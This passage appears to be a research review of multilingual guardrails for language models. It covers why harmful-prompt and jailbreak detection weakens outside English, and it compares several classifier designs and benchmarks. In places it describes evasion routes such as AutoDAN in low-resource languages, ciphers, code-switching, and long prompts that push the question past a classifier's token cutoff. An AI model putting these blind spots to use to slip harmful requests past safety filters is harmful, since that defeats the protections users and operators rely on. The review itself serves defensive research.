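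| Guardrail | English question alone | Non-English question alone | Non-English question with English role-play instruction | Non-English question with AutoDAN instruction in the same language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-Defensive | 90% | 72% | 100% | 57% |
| MD-Judge | 86% | 23% | 99% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 60% | 46% | 34% | 25% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 67% | 62% | 55% | 51% |

The explanation fits Aegis-Defensive and MD-Judge fairly well. Both caught nearly every non-English question when the English instruction came first and far fewer when the instruction was in the same language as the question. Because controls are missing, it is unclear how much of that difference comes from translation and how much from AutoDAN.

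Losing the English instruction can't explain why the two Llama Guard models did worse on the AutoDAN prompts, because that instruction lowered their detection rates. Extra text of any kind may have interfered with their classification of the question.

Cues in the instruction also can't explain the drop between the first two columns, where the prompts had no instruction and MD-Judge lost 63 points. MD-Judge may have relied on English words in the question itself, such as the names of drugs or weapons. But that version of the cue explanation is hard to distinguish from the scarcity explanation, because a classifier trained on harmful requests only in English has little chance to learn anything except how they look in English.

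### Scattered internal representations

Each layer of a language model converts a prompt into a long list of numbers called activations. Ideally, prompts with the same meaning produce similar activations in any language. Jiang and colleagues argue that jailbreaks with the same intent instead cluster by language, and that harmful and harmless prompts are less clearly separated in low-resource languages. They train their detector, MLJailDe, to bring the language clusters together.

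To study why detection falls outside English, researchers find a direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts in English or other high-resource languages, then use it to score prompts in other languages. Detection can fail there because the scores shift or because they overlap. Suppose harmful English prompts score about 8, harmless ones about 2, and the threshold is 5. If harmful Swahili prompts score about 4 and harmless ones about 0, the scores still separate the two groups, but every harmful prompt falls below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 2 would fix this. If harmful and harmless Swahili prompts both score anywhere from 0 to 4, no threshold will separate them.

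Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, argue that detection falls mostly because harmful prompts score lower in low-resource languages. They tested three open chat models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. However, a direction learned from ten high-resource languages, which gives each prompt its score, still separated harmful from harmless prompts well in most low-resource languages, including several where the models rarely refused. One or two labelled examples each of harmful and harmless prompts in the new language were often enough to set a better threshold.

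The harmless prompts in that test were easy to recognise, and *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) shows how much this matters. Balani and Panda trained a simple classifier on the English activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the models Aziz and colleagues used, and applied it to nine other languages. The easy test combined harmful requests with ordinary instructions from an unrelated dataset. The hard test used XSTest, in which harmless prompts closely resemble harmful ones. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5.

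| Language | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The classifier's performance barely dropped on the hard test in high-resource languages, but in Amharic it did little better than guessing. Aya Expanse, a model from another family, showed almost the same pattern. The loss is in AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, so changing the threshold can't repair it. On the easy test, the classifier could rely on superficial differences such as prompt length, which alone gave an AUROC of 0.688, compared with 0.534 on the hard test.

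Bad translation could produce the same pattern. Balani and Panda checked for it by translating the prompts back into English and measuring how many character sequences matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had similar match scores, but the loss in Telugu was five to ten times as large, so poor overall translation is an unlikely cause. The check is weaker evidence against mistakes in single words, which hardly change the match score but can decide whether a prompt is harmful. The harmful prompts also differed between the two tests, so the harmless look-alikes may not account for the whole loss.

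Another possible cause is the number of tokens a model uses per word. For each word of the English original, Qwen2.5 used about eight tokens in Telugu and about one in Mandarin Chinese. When Balani and Panda controlled for both token count and translation quality, resource level no longer reliably predicted the loss. Hindi is an exception, with slightly more tokens per word than Amharic but a far smaller loss. Nine languages are too few to establish which factor matters more.

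Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much of the English signal survives in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They took the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts in English (r) and in the other language (t), and calculated:

retained share = (r · t) / (r · r) × 100%

A score of 100% means that harmful prompts in another language move the activations as far along the English direction as harmful English prompts do, and 0% means no movement along it. Nearly every combination of model and language scored below 10%, and several scores were negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%. Rewriting the prompts with local cultural references had little effect compared with the gap between English and the other languages.

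A model with a low retained share may still separate harmful from harmless Hausa along some other direction, which a classifier trained on Hausa could learn to use. The results are also hard to reconcile with those of Aziz and colleagues. Oppong and colleagues found a negative share for Amharic in Llama, meaning that harmful prompts scored lower than harmless ones on average, whereas Aziz and colleagues found scores well above chance in the same language and model family. The teams used different prompts and layers, and Aziz and colleagues derived their direction from ten languages instead of English alone. Because the results change this much with the method, they are a weak basis for choosing between the explanations.

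All three teams studied chat models. Their findings probably matter for guardrails too, because developers build many guardrails by fine-tuning the same kinds of model. These guardrails also normally apply a fixed threshold, as *TWGuard* (2026) notes, so a shift in scores would directly change their detection rate. But fine-tuning alters the activations, and none of the teams checked whether the English direction remains afterward.

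False alarms can help show whether a guardrail's scores have shifted or whether its scores for safe and harmful prompts overlap more. If scores shift down, the guardrail should miss more harmful prompts and wrongly flag fewer safe ones. If they shift up, the opposite should happen, as in the early HaloGuard design. If the overlap grows, both kinds of error can rise. Aegis-Defensive caught fewer MultiJail questions outside English and wrongly flagged more safe prompts in low-resource languages on the Aegis set. That looks more like overlap than a simple shift, although the two results come from different test sets and mixes of languages.

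### Translation errors

Translation errors can make a guardrail look worse than it is. *CultureGuard* (2025), which presents a method for building multilingual safety data, distinguishes errors that change whether a prompt is safe from errors that alter its meaning in other ways. The method translates each text back into English and keeps only those whose safety label stays the same. Yang and colleagues used Google Translate for three of their test sets and list possible inaccuracies as a limitation.

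MultiJail contains translation errors, even though human translators produced it. For the Stanford study, native speakers rated all 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations. They judged 40 to be poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car became one about warming it up, and "drugs" became "medicine". In Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it. A guardrail that correctly labels the car-warming question safe is scored as having missed a harmful prompt.

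The guardrail tests used the same MultiJail translations, so this finding applies to classifiers more directly than any other in the Stanford study. If all 40 of the worst translations had lost their harmful meaning, a perfect guardrail would appear to miss about 4% of the questions in those three languages. That is close to the roughly 5 points that Llama Guard 3 lost between English and non-English questions, but far less than the 15 to 17 points that Llama Guard 2 and Aegis-Defensive lost, or the 63 that MD-Judge lost. The error rate could be higher in Swahili or Javanese, which the native speakers didn't rate.

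Translation errors explain even less of the further drop on AutoDAN prompts. The bare questions and the AutoDAN prompts came from the same translated dataset, so a mistranslated question would normally lower detection on both. Only translation errors in the AutoDAN instruction, or in how it fits around the question, could add to the drop.

Translation quality mattered little for most questions in the Stanford study, explaining about 1% of the variation in τ. But bad translations were concentrated among the extreme τ values, including six severely bad ones among the 50 highest values in the rated languages.

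Some questions became harder to handle safely even when they were translated perfectly. Native speakers examined 30 such cases with very high τ values and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some mentioned US-specific things, such as Social Security numbers, and others sounded less threatening or more formal in the new language. Because the sample was small, Zhang and colleagues treat culture as a plausible but unestablished cause. A guardrail trained on English examples could have the same difficulty, and checking the translations for errors wouldn't reveal it.

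## Training classifiers that work across languages

Most multilingual guardrails start from English safety examples translated into other languages. In the clearest experiment on this, adding translations improved detection far more than the special training method built on top of them. Several of these classifiers also do well in languages absent from their safety training, at least on plain harmful prompts. Much less is known about how they handle automated jailbreaks in those languages.

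### Translated safety examples

PolyGuard, a family of classifiers that Kumar and colleagues released in 2025, has one of the largest training sets of this kind. According to Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, the set contains 1.9 million examples in 17 languages. Some are real conversations between people and chatbots. The others are human-checked machine translations of WildGuardMix, an English safety dataset.

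The extra data seems to help most in languages with plenty of text. *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurately several guardrails labelled prompts in 53 natural languages. PolyGuard's accuracy was 94% in high-resource languages, 12 points above Llama Guard 3, but 79% in low-resource languages, only 3 points above. At least 36 of the 53 languages are not among PolyGuard's 17, so it probably had no safety examples in many of the low-resource ones.

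Shan and Yang trained SEALGuard in a similar way, on prompts machine-translated into nine Southeast Asian languages. Its 97% detection rate shows that a classifier can learn these languages from machine-translated examples. But because the training and test prompts came from the same benchmark, the result doesn't show that this learning carries over to other languages.

### HaloGuard's matched pairs

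If only harmful prompts are translated, a classifier can learn to treat a script itself as a sign of harm, as an early version of HaloGuard did with Chinese. The data for the released version, described in *HaloGuard 1.0*, has both harmful and harmless prompts in 46 languages.

The developers began with a written safety policy that has 2,940 narrow subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, a language model wrote a harmful prompt and a harmless counterpart together. The two share a topic and much of their vocabulary but differ in what the user wants. For example, a request for help with arson might share the word "accelerant" with a question about investigating fires. Both prompts imitate the length and tone of a real prompt, because synthetic prompts tend to be unusually tidy and a classifier could learn to detect tidiness instead of harmful intent.

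The full dataset has about 1.26 million prompts. About 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful subject, and 17% are ordinary requests.

The smaller of the two HaloGuard models has 0.8 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as Llama Guard 3. It averaged an F1 of 90.9 on seven benchmarks, missing 9.5% of harmful prompts and flagging 4.3% of harmless ones. The larger model, with 4 billion parameters, averaged 92.0 and flagged 3.5% of harmless prompts. These benchmarks are mainly in English, so the averages are weak evidence of how well the models work in the other 45 languages.

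The developers also reviewed the remaining errors and concluded that most of the prompts HaloGuard appeared to miss were harmless but mislabeled as harmful in the benchmark. If this is true of the smaller model, its real miss rate is below about 5%. This conclusion needs some caution because the company was judging its own product's mistakes. Reviewing disagreements between the classifier and the benchmark also can't find prompts that both label wrongly. Mislabeling matters beyond HaloGuard because translating a benchmark copies any wrong labels into every language.

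### Explanations before labels

MrGuard uses much less translated data, with about 6,000 non-English examples alongside 30,000 English ones. Yang and colleagues trained it in two stages.

In the first stage, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct learned to imitate worked examples in which an explanation came before the label. The team took English prompts and labels from the Aegis 2.0 dataset and had GPT-4o-mini write a short explanation for each label. GPT-4o-mini also translated 2,000 of the prompts into Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Spanish and labelled each translation. The team discarded any translation whose new label differed from the original. Each remaining translation had one explanation in English and another in its own language.

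The second stage used reinforcement learning with a curriculum that went from easier prompts to harder ones. GPT-4o-mini translated another 2,000 English prompts and rewrote them with local slang, places and foods. The team graded each version's difficulty by translating it back into English and scoring its similarity to the original, where 1 means the same meaning. Training started with versions scoring above 0.85, moved to those between 0.7 and 0.85, and ended with the rest.

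This grading does not distinguish idiomatic prompts from prompts whose meaning has changed, because both can have low similarity. The native speakers who rated the hardest versions found some of each.

The reinforcement learning method is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes several answers, and each answer earns a reward with up to four parts:

- 1 point for the correct format, or −1 for the wrong one
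- 1 point for the correct label, or −1 for the wrong one
- up to 1 point more or less, depending on how confidently a second classifier can label the prompt using the explanation
- 0.5 or 1 point for explaining a harder prompt in its own language

GRPO then compares each answer's reward, r, with the rewards of the other answers to the same prompt:

advantage = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

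Suppose the model writes four answers to an easy prompt. Three have the correct label and earn 2.8 points each, and one has the wrong label and earns −0.8. The mean is 1.9 and the standard deviation is 1.8, so the correct answers each have an advantage of 0.5 and the wrong one has −1.5. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Yang and colleagues removed parts of the training to see what each contributed. The table gives average F1 scores across several languages. Aya, like XSafety, contains only harmful prompts.

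| Version of MrGuard | RTP-LX | Aya | XSafety |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 84.05 | 95.05 | 88.78 |
| Reinforcement learning without the curriculum | 87.02 | 97.20 | 91.55 |
| Full training | 89.27 | 98.18 | 93.48 |

Most of MrGuard's improvement came from the first stage of its training. Reinforcement learning added 2 to 3 points, and the curriculum added another 1 to 2. NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 guardrail started from the same base model and English dataset, but its F1 on XSafety was only 35. MrGuard's first stage added both translations and explanations, so the 54-point gap between the two guardrails can't be attributed to either one alone.

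MrGuard's scores were only slightly lower in languages that were absent from its safety training. On XSafety, its F1 was 94.56 in the languages included in that training and 92.06 in French, Hindi and Japanese. On RTP-LX, which also has safe prompts, F1 was 90.95 in the included languages and 86.90 in the absent ones. The base model already had some ability in the absent languages from its general training, so only safety classification in them was new.

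The explanations aren't always reliable. GPT-4.1-mini rated between 81% and 93% of their sentences as coherent, depending on the language. Rewarding explanations in the user's own language also slightly lowered accuracy on two of the three datasets. Yang and colleagues kept the reward because, without it, the model wrote its explanations mostly in English.

### A few languages to cover a hundred

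Bansal and Mishra built CREST to cover 100 languages with safety examples in only 13. They started from XLM-R, a model that had learned from unlabelled text in 100 languages and represents each sentence as a list of numbers. They chose the 13 languages and trained the classifier as follows:

1. They translated the MultiJail questions into all 100 languages.
2. They ran the translations through XLM-R and averaged the results to get one point per language.
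3. They sorted the 100 points into eight clusters, so that languages with similar representations were together.
4. They chose one or two high-resource languages from each cluster and translated the Aegis 2.0 training data into them.
5. They trained XLM-R on all 13 languages to label prompts safe or unsafe.

The larger CREST model has 560 million parameters. Bansal and Mishra tested it on six translated benchmarks in 11 low-resource languages outside the 13. Its F1 averaged about 85 across those languages, compared with 86 in English. Icelandic had the lowest average, at 83.

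These averages make CREST look better than it is, because several of the benchmarks contain only harmful prompts and so reward over-flagging. JBB-Behaviors is harder because it has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests on matching topics. A classifier that flagged everything would score 66.7 on it. The larger CREST model scored 78.1 in English but 71.5 in Hausa and 68.6 in Thai.

The next table gives average F1 scores for models that Bansal and Mishra trained on Hindi, Chinese or both. They tested each model on six languages from the Indic cluster, which includes Hindi, and six from the East and Southeast Asian cluster, which includes Chinese.

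| Training language | Indic languages | East and Southeast Asian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 86.3 | 85.1 |
| Chinese | 82.7 | 85.8 |
| Hindi and Chinese | 87.6 | 87.4 |

Training on a language from the same cluster helped by almost 4 points in the Indic group but by less than 1 point in the other group. Training on both languages worked best in each group, so variety seems to matter as well as similarity. A comparison with 13 randomly chosen languages would show how much the clustering itself contributes.

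The case for training on a related language is stronger. A model trained on Hindi scored 83.9 in Assamese, while one trained on Assamese scored 84.7. In Sindhi, the Hindi model scored 86.1, slightly higher than the 85.6 of a model trained on Sindhi. Translating the training data into these two languages would therefore have gained very little.

CREST's main weakness is text originally written in languages other than English. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a benchmark of region-specific harms that includes naturally collected text, the larger CREST model had an F1 of 56.8. The smaller one scored 69.4, and DuoGuard, a guardrail of similar size, scored 76.6. Bansal and Mishra treat this result as a sign of how much their other scores depend on machine translation.

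### Using the target model's own representations

OmniGuard uses the activations that the target model produces when it processes a prompt, whereas a standard guardrail has to process every prompt separately. The target model in the main experiment was Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

Verma and colleagues first looked for the layer whose activations depended most on meaning and least on language. They gave the model English sentences with their translations and calculated a universality score for each layer:

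U-Score = average similarity between sentences and their translations − average similarity between unrelated sentences

Similarity here means cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction. A layer's score is the average similarity between translations minus the average between unrelated sentences, so averages of 0.8 and 0.3 give a score of 0.5. Without the subtraction, a layer could score well just by producing similar activations for every sentence.

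The score peaked at layer 57 of 81. A classifier using this layer averaged 73% accuracy on four toxicity tests, compared with 64% for layer 10 and 59% for the last layer.

The team then trained a small neural network to label prompts from the activations at layer 57, leaving the target model unchanged. They used 2,800 English examples, half of them harmful, and translated them into 28 other natural languages and 8 ciphers, such as one that shifts every letter along the alphabet.

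OmniGuard was tested on 24 natural languages and 12 ciphers absent from its training. For comparison, PolyGuard was trained further on the same 37 languages and ciphers as OmniGuard. The table gives accuracy on four of the seven test sets.

| Test set | Contents | OmniGuard | PolyGuard with further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Harmful prompts only | 86.5% | 72.5% |
| AdvBench | Harmful prompts only | 84.3% | 73.6% |
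| Toxicity Jigsaw | Harmful and harmless text | 72.8% | 74.1% |
| Toxic Text | Harmful and harmless text | 71.4% | 72.3% |

OmniGuard was well ahead on all five harmful-only sets but slightly behind on both mixed ones, so some of its lead may come from flagging more inputs overall. The ciphers also complicate the comparison because they make up a third of the new "languages". The results by resource level cover all the languages and use the original PolyGuard. In those results, PolyGuard was 6 points ahead in high-resource languages, while OmniGuard was 6 points ahead in low-resource ones and 52 points ahead on ciphers.

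Accuracy just above 70% on the mixed sets is consistent with Balani and Panda's finding that such classifiers do much worse when harmless prompts are hard to tell from harmful ones. Toxic comments also differ from requests for help with a crime, so the difference in task could partly explain the lower accuracy.

An advantage of this design is that the guardrail has the same language abilities as the target model, which avoids the mismatch between an English-trained guardrail and a multilingual chatbot. OmniGuard tended to be more accurate in languages that the target model handled well, which are also the languages where the model could give the most useful harmful answers.

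OmniGuard is also fast, because the target model has already done most of the computation. In a speed test, it took 0.04 seconds, while the fastest ordinary guardrail took 4.85 seconds. But only someone with access to the target model's activations, such as the model's developer, can use it.

### Pulling jailbreaks together

Jiang and colleagues designed MLJailDe around their view that jailbreaks cluster by language inside a model. Unlike the other classifiers, it labels prompts as jailbreak or benign, not as harmful or harmless. They started with 540 English training prompts, half of them jailbreaks, and expanded them into ten low-resource languages with a back-translation filter:

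1. A language model translates each prompt into each language three times, then translates all three versions back into English.
2. It scores how closely each back-translation matches the original from 1 to 5, and the filter discards versions below 4.
3. The filter checks that each remaining version still works. A benign prompt must get much the same answer as the original, and a jailbreak must still produce a harmful answer.
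4. The filter keeps the best version in each language, or none if all three fail.

This left 2,232 benign and 1,239 jailbreak samples, including the English originals. By these totals, about 73% of the possible benign translations passed, but only 36% of the jailbreak translations did. The difference fits Deng and colleagues' finding that a translated jailbreak instruction often works less well. Because the filter removed failed translations, MLJailDe learned from jailbreaks that still worked in each language.

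The relative-distance loss is a number that training tries to reduce. The model represents each prompt as a list of 128 numbers, and s is the cosine similarity between two prompts. For a prompt i and another prompt p with the same label, the loss is:

loss = −log( exp(sᵢₚ / 0.1) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ / 0.1) )

The sum covers every other prompt in the batch, the group of prompts that the model processes together. Training averages the result over all the prompts that share i's label.

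Suppose a batch contains a Swahili jailbreak, a Tamil jailbreak and a benign Swahili prompt. The Swahili jailbreak has a similarity of 0.6 to the Tamil jailbreak and 0.5 to the benign prompt. The fraction is e⁶ / (e⁶ + e⁵), or 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If training lowers the benign prompt's similarity to 0.2, the fraction rises to 0.98 and the loss falls to 0.02. Raising the similarity of the two jailbreaks would also lower the loss. The loss depends on how similar prompts with the same label are, relative to prompts with different labels.

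Jiang and colleagues say they aim to group jailbreaks with the same intent, but the loss uses only the two labels, so a jailbreak about theft and another about weapons count as a match. When they counted only translations of the same prompt as matches, the classifier caught every jailbreak but flagged noticeably more benign prompts.

A second loss penalises wrong labels, with more weight on jailbreaks because the dataset contains fewer of them. The total is 55% relative-distance loss and 45% classification loss.

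In the best of five runs, MLJailDe reached an F1 of 98.5% on 660 test prompts in 11 languages. The five runs averaged 97.3%. GPT-5, given a simple instruction to label each prompt safe or unsafe, scored 95.5%. It caught slightly more jailbreaks than MLJailDe but raised more false alarms.

To test the classifier on unseen languages, the team left one language at a time out of the training data and measured performance on that language. F1 averaged 97.1% over the ten languages, with a low of 87.7% in Burmese. When they left out six languages at once, F1 stayed above 95%. These results are impressive for such a small training set, but the test set is small too. Each language has only 30 jailbreaks, so each additional miss lowers its detection rate by over 3 points. The same 30 jailbreaks are used in every language, so the average is less certain than it would be if each language had its own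 set.

The team's other experiments suggest that translation accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

| Training | F1 |
|---|---|
| Full method, English data only | 19.1% |
| Full method, unfiltered translations | 96.7% |
| Full method, filtered translations (best run) | 98.5% |
| Same base model, filtered translations, neither special loss | 96.8% |

Adding unfiltered translations raised F1 by almost 78 points. The filter and the losses each appear to add nearly 2 more, but the five runs of the full method ranged from 96.6% to 98.5%, so much of those gains could be due to chance. Jiang and colleagues also compared training settings on the test set, which tends to slightly inflate the best result.

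MLJailDe processes at most 512 tokens of a prompt, but the prompts in its speed test averaged 1,526, so it may have labelled many of them from their opening alone. An opening could be enough to recognise a familiar jailbreak instruction, but the classifier would miss a harmful question near the end of a long prompt.

### Automated jailbreaks in unseen languages

Most of the classifiers' results in languages outside their safety training come from plain harmful prompts. For each classifier, the table lists the test closest to an automated jailbreak in such a language.

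| Classifier | Closest test | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | BabelSafe queries with text from AutoDAN and PAIR | Separate results for unseen languages |
| SEALGuard | Nine jailbreak techniques in ten languages | Techniques and languages outside its training data |
| HaloGuard | Adversarial prompts, mainly in English, among its seven main benchmarks | Unseen languages |
| MrGuard | Code-switched and padded prompts, some in unseen languages | An automated search |
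| CREST | JBB-Judge prompts in 11 unseen languages | Information on how the prompts were made |
| OmniGuard | Harmful prompts in 24 unseen natural languages | A separate result for automated jailbreaks |
| MLJailDe | Jailbreaks in ten languages, each left out of training in turn | Information on whether a program generated them |

PolyGuard has the most direct result on automated attacks. Its larger model caught fewer than a tenth of BabelSafe's attack-enhanced queries, far fewer than BabelGuard did, even though all of those queries were in languages with plenty of training text.

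CREST may have come closest to the full test. On JBB-Judge, which is part of a benchmark for jailbreak attacks, the larger CREST model had an F1 between 82 and 89 in the 11 unseen languages, compared with 89 in English. The result is encouraging if the set includes automated jailbreaks, but the prompts would still be translations of English attacks.

A search run in Swahili may find wordings unlike anything in a training set translated from English. A classifier that scores well on translated jailbreaks may therefore still miss the kind of prompt that Yang and colleagues used in 2024.

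## Translation, policy text, response checks and the cost of false alarms

An operator who can't retrain a guardrail can still change the text it classifies, add a second check or move the threshold. Translating prompts into English has the broadest support, but the evidence for all these measures comes from harmful text other than multilingual AutoDAN prompts. Each measure also affects how many safe prompts the guardrail blocks, which matters a great deal because almost every prompt in ordinary traffic is safe.

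### Translating the prompt into English

Translating each prompt into English first lets the guardrail label it in its strongest language. In principle, this also turns a Korean jailbreak instruction into an English one, which could help a guardrail such as MD-Judge that seems to rely on English wording.

Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *Translate, then Detect*, tested the two approaches on toxic comments in 17 languages. For each language, they compared the best pairing of a translator and an English classifier with the best available classifier that worked on the original text. Translation did better in 13 of 16 languages, but in only three of seven when the direct classifier's training data came from the same source as the test data. Picking the best of many pairings somewhat overstates translation's advantage, but translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages when the team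 held the classifier constant.

Translating first helped more in languages with more text online and better translation systems. It may therefore help least where guardrails are weakest, and Bell and colleagues warn that it could widen the gap between languages. In another of their comparisons, however, with Llama 3.1 8B as the classifier, translating first improved accuracy in six of seven low-resource languages.

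A chat model can also refuse to translate toxic text, as Llama 3.1 8B sometimes did. Fine-tuning it for translation reduced refusals in every language. A chat model might also follow a jailbreak prompt's instructions instead of translating them, a risk that toxic comments don't pose.

Translation errors can make a safety classifier less accurate. *X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) combines a translator for 132 languages with an English classifier. The system labelled 97.2% of 500 English chatbot replies correctly, but only 70.4% of the same replies translated into other languages. Since the classifier works in English, translation probably accounts for most of the loss. The test may exaggerate the problem, because Google's software translated the replies out of English and X-Guard then translated them back, whereas a message written in Hindi would need only one translation.

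The table compares X-Guard's accuracy with that of Llama Guard 3 8B, which classified the text directly.

| Language | X-Guard | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 97.2% | 92.4% |
| Hindi | 85.0% | 72.8% |
| German | 82.8% | 79.0% |
| Portuguese | 81.6% | 80.2% |
| Thai | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| Italian | 73.1% | 80.4% |
| Spanish | 70.8% | 80.6% |
| French | 70.4% | 87.2% |

X-Guard did better in four of the seven other languages. Its low scores in French and Spanish can't come from a shortage of text. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced the low scores in several languages to specific translation failures. An operator would need to test a translator in each language.

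Even a good translation can lose meaning. *Opir* (2026), which presents a family of small safety classifiers, points out that some culturally specific harms have no English equivalent.

Translation also adds a delay, because the guardrail can't start until the translator finishes. Most translators generate one token at a time, so the delay grows with the length of the prompt, and AutoDAN prompts are long. A small English classifier can offset some of this delay. It may not reduce accuracy, since Bell and colleagues got the best results from translation followed by a traditional classifier in six of seven low-resource languages.

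### Sentra-Guard's reported results

*Sentra-Guard* (Hasan, Mehedi and colleagues, 2025) reports far better figures for a translation-based system, with 99.98% accuracy and an average delay of 47 milliseconds. The system translates each prompt into English, then combines three scores: the prompt's similarity to stored harmful and safe prompts, a trained classifier's score, and a general-purpose model's estimate of whether the text fits the label "harmful".

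The paper has several inconsistencies that make these figures hard to trust:

- It reports 99.94% accuracy on a set of 100 harmful prompts, where only whole percentages are possible.
- It describes a second dataset both as training data and as data kept only for testing.
- It says that 15% of the main dataset, HarmBench-28K, was for testing. That would be about 4,200 prompts if the name reflects the size, but the results cover 24,145 harmful test prompts.
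- The general-purpose model took 385 milliseconds when tested alone, about eight times as long as the whole system that contains it.

Sentra-Guard also cuts each prompt to 64 tokens, so a long jailbreak instruction could push the harmful question outside the text it checks. Hasan and colleagues list translation from low-resource languages as a weakness. Operators would need an independent test before relying on the system.

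### Matching prompts against known English attacks

Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, tested a filter that needs no translation or training. It uses a multilingual embedding model, which converts text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, even in different languages. The filter compares each new prompt with a "codebook" of 13,811 English attack prompts and keeps the highest similarity:

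s(x) = max f(x) · f(c), over every prompt c in the codebook

Here f(x) is the embedding of prompt x, scaled to length 1, so the product is the cosine similarity. The filter blocks the prompt if s(x) reaches the threshold.

The table shows recall with false positives held to about 1%. The other languages are Russian, Chinese and Arabic.

| Test set | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-Guard prompt injection | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
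| Prompt-injection-safety (also the source of the codebook) | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
| JBB-Behaviors | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

Detection depended much more on the kind of attack than on the language. The filter detected repetitive, template-like attacks in all four languages but missed nearly everything in the more varied Aegis 2.0 set. Alanova and colleagues describe detection as reliable on the first two sets, but at this false positive rate it is reliable only on the first.

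They also report that the filter cut successful jailbreaks by 96% on the set that supplied the codebook. In one of these tests, with Russian prompts and the chat model Qwen3-4B, the number fell from 214 to 5. The published success rates imply that only 8 of the 500 harmful prompts passed the filter, a recall of about 98%. At a threshold that held false positives to 1%, recall for those translations was 22%, so the jailbreak test almost certainly used a much lower threshold. A threshold that caught about 76% of the harmful Russian prompts in this set also flagged about 35% of the safe ones, and one that caught 98% would flag more.

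A larger codebook catches more harmful prompts but also flags more safe ones. Because the filter keeps the highest similarity, adding an entry can raise any prompt's score but never lower it. Going from a quarter of the codebook to all of it raised recall on Google-translated Arabic prompts from 66% to 83%, but false positives rose from 27% to 46%.

AutoDAN rewrites existing text, so some of its prompts might stay close enough to a known attack for the filter to catch them. The filter is less likely to catch a prompt the more the search changes its wording. Alanova and colleagues recommend the codebook only as a first filter, followed by other checks.

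### Changing the policy in the guardrail's input

Llama Guard-style guardrails take a written policy as part of their input, so an operator can change the policy without retraining the model. In the 2024 study, Yang and colleagues compared each guardrail's default policy with one specific to the test set. Each cell gives the F1 score with the default policy, then with the test-specific policy.

| Guardrail | Moderation, English | Moderation, other languages | RTP-LX, English | RTP-LX, other languages |
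|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-Defensive | 66.75 → 69.33 | 56.40 → 60.66 | 86.89 → 85.63 | 86.59 → 88.28 |
| MD-Judge | 76.80 → 80.59 | 67.03 → 63.56 | 92.13 → 92.91 | 43.14 → 50.19 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 75.88 → 81.31 | 73.54 → 77.99 | 40.33 → 53.26 | 35.80 → 51.75 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78.21 → 80.89 | 74.23 → 76.55 | 49.40 → 60.17 | 45.30 → 50.19 |

Fourteen of the 16 scores rose. The largest gain, almost 16 points, was for Llama Guard 2 on the non-English part of RTP-LX. The clearest exception was MD-Judge on the non-English Moderation prompts, where F1 fell from 67.03 to 63.56, although the same change helped in English. MD-Judge may apply an unfamiliar policy less well to text in other languages.

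A specific policy takes little effort to write and is usually worth having, but it does little to reduce English's lead over the other languages, which grew in four of the eight comparisons and shrank in the other four. Most of the benefit probably comes from bringing the guardrail's definition of "unsafe" closer to the one used to label the test data, so an operator with a vague policy should expect less.

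### Checking the reply

A jailbreak instruction has to be in the prompt to influence the target model, but the reply doesn't need to repeat it. If the attack works, the reply contains the harmful content, and a guardrail that checks only the reply can label it without the instruction interfering. The instruction can still shape the reply, for example by asking for a story. The language problem also remains, because chatbots usually answer in the user's language.

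Atil and colleagues trained a small response classifier on embeddings of Qwen2.5 7B's replies to plain harmful questions in ten languages. The training data included no replies to jailbreaks. They tested the classifier on replies to two jailbreaks, one that rewrites the request as formal logic and one that uses an instruction optimised against GPT-4o. For each test, the table gives the best result from 18 versions of the classifier.

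| Replies in the test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five other models, plain questions | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| All six models, logic jailbreak | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| All six models, optimised jailbreak | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Atil and colleagues conclude that the classifier generalises well to jailbreaks but not to other models' replies to plain questions. The second conclusion is doubtful, because recall was 0.89 on both the plain questions and the optimised jailbreak, and only precision differed. Across the models and languages, about 15% of the replies to plain questions were unsafe, compared with 64% of those to the optimised jailbreak. That difference alone would lower precision on the plain questions.

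Given those shares, the classifier wrongly flagged roughly 13% of safe replies to plain questions and 20% of safe replies to the jailbreak. This estimate ignores garbled replies, which the classifier was also supposed to flag. Both rates would be far too high for a chatbot with many ordinary users.

An operator can also prompt the target model to check its own answer. This reduced GPT-4o's unsafe replies to the logic jailbreak by 67% to 94%, depending on the language. Smaller models benefited much less, and Qwen2.5 7B's unsafe replies to plain English questions more than doubled.

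### When two miss rates multiply

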